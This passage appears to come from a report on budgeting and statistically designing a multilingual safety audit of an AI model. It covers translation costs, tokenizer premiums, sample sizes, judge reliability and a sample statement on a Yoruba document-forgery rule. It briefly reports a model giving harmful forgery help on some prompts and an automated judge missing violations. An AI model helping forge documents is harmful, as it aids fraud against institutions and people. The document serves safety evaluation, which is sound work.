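| Answers | 2,000 × 30 × 5 | 300,000 |
| Combinations of rule and language | 40 × 30 | 1,200 |

### The budget

Machine translation costs very little. Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists a rate of $20 per million characters, charged on the English text once for each target language. At 120 characters a prompt, the 58,000 translations come to 6.96 million characters, or about $139.

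Checking the translations is far more expensive. If a bilingual reader spends two minutes on each one, the work takes about 1,930 hours. The median wage for interpreters and translators in the United States was $28.93 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. At that rate, checking costs about $55,900, or 96 cents per translation. The XSafety team seems to have paid much less in 2023. It spent $3,000 on proofreading, or roughly 12 cents per translation if that covered all 2,800 items in each of nine languages.

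The cost of the answers depends on their length. Suppose an English prompt takes 40 tokens and an English answer 300, and the other languages need twice as many tokens for the same content. The model then reads about 24 million tokens and writes 177 million. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, after a 50% discount for accepting delayed answers. At those prices the answers would cost about $3,630, compared with about $4,540 at the discounted rates in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* for the same number of tokens.

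A cheap model such as Claude Haiku 5.5 could grade all 300,000 answers for about $29, assuming 1,000 tokens of instructions and a 50-token verdict each time. Using Fable 5.2 as the judge would cost about $2,300. Either way, people have to check the judge. The budget below covers two native speakers per language, who each read 200 answers at two minutes an answer. They are paid the translators' wage because there is no official wage for annotators.

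| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 6.96 million characters | $139 |
| Checking translations | 1,933 hours | $55,900 |
| Answers from Fable 5.2 | 300,000 | $3,630 |
| Grading by Haiku 5.5 | 300,000 | $29 |
| Human check of the judge | 400 hours | $11,600 |
| Total | | about $71,300 |

Paying people accounts for about 95% of the total, so their rates matter far more than the price of the model. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 27-3091.00* lists pay of $17.82 an hour or less for the lowest-paid tenth of translators in the United States and $49.84 or more for the highest-paid tenth. The audit would cost about $45,000 at the lower rate and about $120,000 at the higher one. These wage figures leave out self-employed translators, who hold more than a quarter of the jobs, and are a poor guide to what a Yoruba speaker in Nigeria would charge.

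The budget also leaves out employers' overheads and the work of writing 2,000 good English prompts. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer and the developer bills them as output, that adds $6,000. Having one person read all 300,000 answers would take 10,000 hours and cost about $289,000.

### Why some languages need more tokens

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. It gives common strings of characters their own tokens and breaks rarer ones into pieces. Developers build tokenizers from text that is mostly English, so a common English word is often a single token, while a word in Amharic may take several. The token premium is the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number the same text needs in English.

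Three studies measured the premium for o200k, the tokenizer OpenAI used for GPT-4o and the GPT-5 models. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted tokens in translated news, *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) in lessons on fixing Python programs.

| Language | News (Serval) | Human rights text (Câmara) | Python lessons (Roy and colleagues) |
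|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.26 | 1.23 | |
| French | 1.36 | 1.32 | |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.19 | 1.44 |
| Swahili | | 1.42 | |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.53 | 1.72 |
| Bengali | | 1.69 | 1.56 |
| Tamil | | 2.31 | 2.09 |
| Yoruba | | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | | |
| Amharic | | 6.76 | |

Serval and Câmara are both developing their own tokenizers, so they have an interest in showing that existing ones do badly. But anyone can repeat the o200k counts, and the three studies broadly agree. Yoruba's figure in the last column may be lower partly because Roy and colleagues left error names in English. In short Bengali phrases, the premium was 1.65 overall but 2.11 when they excluded items with a lot of English. Most safety prompts contain no untranslated English terms like these, so the higher figures may be a better guide for an audit.

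Some of the premium comes from the length of the translation. In Serval's news texts, the French versions had 1.18 times as many characters as the English, and the tokenizer of recent Claude models produced 1.23 times as many tokens per character for French. Multiplying the two gives the French premium of 1.45.

Tokenization premiums also depend on script. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) found that among languages with fewer speakers, those in Latin script had low premiums and those in other scripts had steep ones. Yoruba does not fit this pattern. It uses Latin script, but some letters have dots below them or tone marks, which tokenizers may represent poorly.

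The choice of tokenizer can matter more than the language. On the same news text, Hindi had a premium of 1.34 with Google's Gemma 3 and 4.56 with Alibaba's Qwen3. Khmer's premium ranged from 2.43 with Gemma 3 to 14.32 with Mistral's tokenizer. The median language in Serval's test had a premium of 1.69 to 2.15, depending on the tokenizer, so the budget's figure of 2 is reasonable for a broad mix of languages.

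Even English text takes more tokens with some models than with others. Serval's English news text came to about 84,000 tokens with the Claude tokenizer and 52,000 to 54,000 with the others. An auditor therefore can't compare two developers' prices per token directly, and should first count the tokens in a sample of prompts with each tokenizer.

The extra tokens that some languages need add little to the total cost. If the tested model needed 6.8 times as many tokens in Amharic as in English, the 10,000 Amharic answers would cost about $420, compared with $62 for English. Limiting every answer to the same number of tokens is a greater risk. With the o200k tokenizer, 1,000 tokens of Yoruba hold only as much content as 320 to 420 tokens of English. Under a 1,000-token limit, the model might be cut off before it gave any harmful details, and so look safer in Yoruba. The limit should be high enough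 for answers to finish in every language.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the model follows the rules on 98% of prompts in English and 95% in another language. The number of prompts needed to detect this difference depends on two choices. The auditor usually accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance, known as 80% power, of detecting a real one. A standard approximation, of the kind used in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, gives the number of prompts in each language:

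n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.95)² ≈ 585

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and 80%. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

Comparing 29 languages with English at a 5% threshold would produce about 1.5 false alarms on average, even if no language were worse. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 3.13 and the number of prompts needed to about 1,180 per language. Comparing every rule separately means 1,160 comparisons, which would produce 58 false alarms on average if left uncorrected, and the correction would require an even stricter threshold.

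| Where the auditor wants to detect a fall from 98% to 95% | Prompts needed | Translations | Cost of checking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language, all rules together | 585 | 585 | $560 |
| Each of 29 languages, all rules together | 1,180 per language | 34,220 | $33,000 |
| Each of 40 rules in each of 29 languages | about 1,810 per rule and language | 2.1 million | $2 million |

The planned audit has 2,000 prompts per language, which is enough for the second row but far too few for the third. It can show that the model follows the rules less often in Yoruba overall, but it usually can't show a slight drop for a single rule. With 50 prompts per rule, it would detect a fall from 98% to 95% at most about one time in eight, even without correcting for multiple comparisons.

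Fifty prompts can still reveal large failures. Without correcting for the 1,160 comparisons, they have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in compliance from 98% to 81%. With the correction, compliance would have to fall to about 63% for the same chance of detection. These figures are approximate because the formula is less accurate when there are few failures.

A model can pass all 50 test prompts and still have a failure rate of several percent. If its true failure rate were 6%, it would have about a 4.5% chance (0.94⁵⁰) of passing them all. The auditor can therefore rule out rates much above 6%, but not 3% or 5%. Lowering that limit to 2% takes about 150 prompts with no failures, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

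### Repeated answers and paired prompts

For each rule in each language, the audit collects five answers to each of 50 prompts. These 250 answers can provide less information than one answer to each of 250 prompts. If the model always fails on two of the 50 prompts and never on the others, the failure rate is 4% whether the auditor collects one answer per prompt or five. Treating the 250 answers as independent would then give a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 5.4.

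*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes between how well a model does on a fixed set of questions and how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Collecting more answers per prompt can remove almost all uncertainty about the first. It helps less with the second, because another set of 50 prompts might have been easier or harder.

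A formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows how much information is lost when results come in groups:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of results in each group, and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how alike results within a group are. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. For 50 prompts with five answers each:

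| Correlation between answers to the same prompt | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 83 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 60 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 |

The same problem arises if the auditor makes many prompts from one template, since they may all succeed or fail together. To get an accurate margin of error, the auditor can draw 50 prompts at random from the original 50, allowing repeats and keeping all five answers with each prompt. The auditor repeats this thousands of times and calculates the failure rate for each draw to see how much it varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples groups of paraphrases in this way. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the true margin of error is twice the reported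 one.

Repeated answers are still useful. If a model fails on a prompt 20% of the time, one try has a 20% chance of revealing the failure and five tries have a 67% chance. Zhang and colleagues found that verdicts changed more between tries in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, so repeats should help most in those languages. Each repeat costs only about 1.2 cents, but paying a person to read it costs about as much as paying one to check a new translation, so human graders should spend most of their time on answers to different prompts.

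The auditor can get more from the same prompts by comparing each English prompt with its own translation. Prompts that succeed in both languages or fail in both say nothing about which language is safer, so only the pairs with different results count. The more the failures overlap, the fewer prompts the auditor needs:

| English failures that also occur in the other language | Prompts needed to detect 98% against 95% |
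|---|---|
| 5%, as expected by chance | 585 |
| Half | about 430 |
| All | about 255 |

The planned audit already uses the same prompts in every language, so comparing results prompt by prompt, known as pairing, adds no cost. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that pairing makes comparisons between two models on the same questions much more precise. On a coding test with 164 questions, pairing and repeated answers together reduced the smallest difference that would count as significant from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. The gain may be smaller when comparing one model in two languages, because some requests become harder in particular languages. A mistranslated prompt also breaks the pair, because it no longer tests the same request.

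### Ways to save and what they give up

The auditor could divide the rules into tiers, much as the Frontier Model Forum suggests for languages. Testing the ten rules whose violation would have the worst consequences in all 30 languages, and the other 30 rules in only ten, would take 28,000 translations instead of 58,000 and save about $29,000 in checking. The auditor could instead spend that money on about 100 extra prompts for each of the ten rules in each language. If the model passed them all, the auditor could put an upper limit of about 2% on the failure rate, rather than 6%. Either way, the audit would have no evidence on 30 rules in 20 languages. Testing a random selection of those rule-language combinations each year would at least stop a developer from knowing in advance which ones the auditor will skip.

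Another way to save is to use the first 50 prompts as a screen and investigate only the combinations with four or more failures. This would catch about 75% of the combinations with a true failure rate of 10%, but only 24% of those with a rate of 5%. If all 1,160 combinations outside English had a true failure rate of 2%, about 20 would be false alarms. The follow-up needs new prompts, and the final estimate should use only those results, because a combination may have failed often on the first 50 by chance, and including them would inflate its estimated failure rate.

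A machine can also do the first round of grading. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends automated tests for screening, alongside regular human review. NAAIMES is the new name of the government network that ran the ten-language test. The guidance mainly covers capability tests and leaves out refusal tests, but this advice applies to them too. Suppose the machine flags 300 of the 10,000 answers in a language. People could read those and 200 randomly chosen answers that it passed, each from a different prompt. Doing this in all 30 languages with one reader takes 500 hours and costs about $14,500, a twentieth of the cost of reading every answer.

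The audit is weakest on the answers that the judge passes. Even if all 200 in the sample are safe, up to about 1.5% of the other passed answers could be unsafe, or roughly 145 in that language. A judge that misses half of the violations, as one did in Japanese, could leave hundreds of them among the passed answers. The auditor can use the human labels to correct the overall violation rate, but this doesn't show which violations the judge missed.

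Machine screening of translations is harder to justify. The automatic quality scores that Zhang and colleagues tested agreed only loosely with native speakers' judgments. Having people check only the low-scoring translations would save most of the $55,900, but many serious errors could get through.

Pooling results from similar languages can look more effective than it is, because the average can hide one weak language, as with Anthropic's pooled rates. If a model has no failures on 50 prompts each in Czech, Slovak and Polish, the combined 150 prompts put an upper limit of about 2% on the average failure rate. But the rate in one of those languages could still be as high as 6%, the same limit its own 50 prompts give. Similar languages can also give very different results, as Czech and Slovak did after Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the larger Llama model on English refusals.

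A compromise is to estimate results for all the languages together, using a statistical model in which each language's estimate also draws on data from the others. NIST recommends considering one such model, the generalized linear mixed model, and found that it often gives more precise estimates. It does this by pulling extreme results from small samples towards the average, which reduces false alarms. But this can also make a language with an unusual weakness look closer to normal, so the auditor should publish the raw counts as well.

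Finally, the auditor could concentrate human graders on the languages where the judge is weakest, such as Japanese and Telugu in the government test. The planned budget pays for graders to check 6,000 answers. They could start with 50 in each language, then check the remaining 4,500 in the ten languages with the most disagreement. Those ten would have 500 checked answers each and the other 20 would have 50, compared with 200 each under an even split.

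This gives more accurate results where the judge needs the most correction, but it could miss a moderate problem elsewhere. Even if people and the judge agree on all 50 answers in a language, the true disagreement rate could still be about 6%. The auditor also has to repeat the first stage in each audit, because the judge's weakest languages can change from one test to the next, as the government network found with Kiswahili.

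I would cut the number of rules before cutting the checks by native speakers. Readers can see which rules a smaller audit left out, but they can't easily tell whether the numbers in a larger, unchecked audit are wrong.

### A statement about one rule in one language

Suppose the auditor tests a rule against helping people forge official documents. In Yoruba, the model gives harmful help at least once in five tries on three of the 50 prompts, and in English on one. It would be misleading to report that the model is 94% safe in Yoruba, or that it fails three times as often as in English. A sound statement would be:

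In November 2026, the auditors tested version 3 of the model on its rule against helping users forge official documents. They used 50 single-message requests in standard written Yoruba, each checked by a native speaker, and collected five answers to each. Two native speakers read all 250 answers. The model gave harmful help at least once on 3 of the 50 requests (6%). For similar requests, the rate is probably between 2% and 16%. In English, it did so on 1 of the 50, which was also one of the three in Yoruba. This difference is too small to show that the model is less safe in Yoruba. The readers judged that the model understood 48 of the Yoruba requests, so its answers to the other two are not evidence that it follows the rule. The auditors made 1,160 comparisons of this kind. They did not test longer conversations, Yoruba mixed with English, or deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards.

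Having two people read every answer for this rule would cost about $480. If the model had passed all 50 requests, the statement should give an upper limit of about 6% on its failure rate instead of calling it fully compliant.
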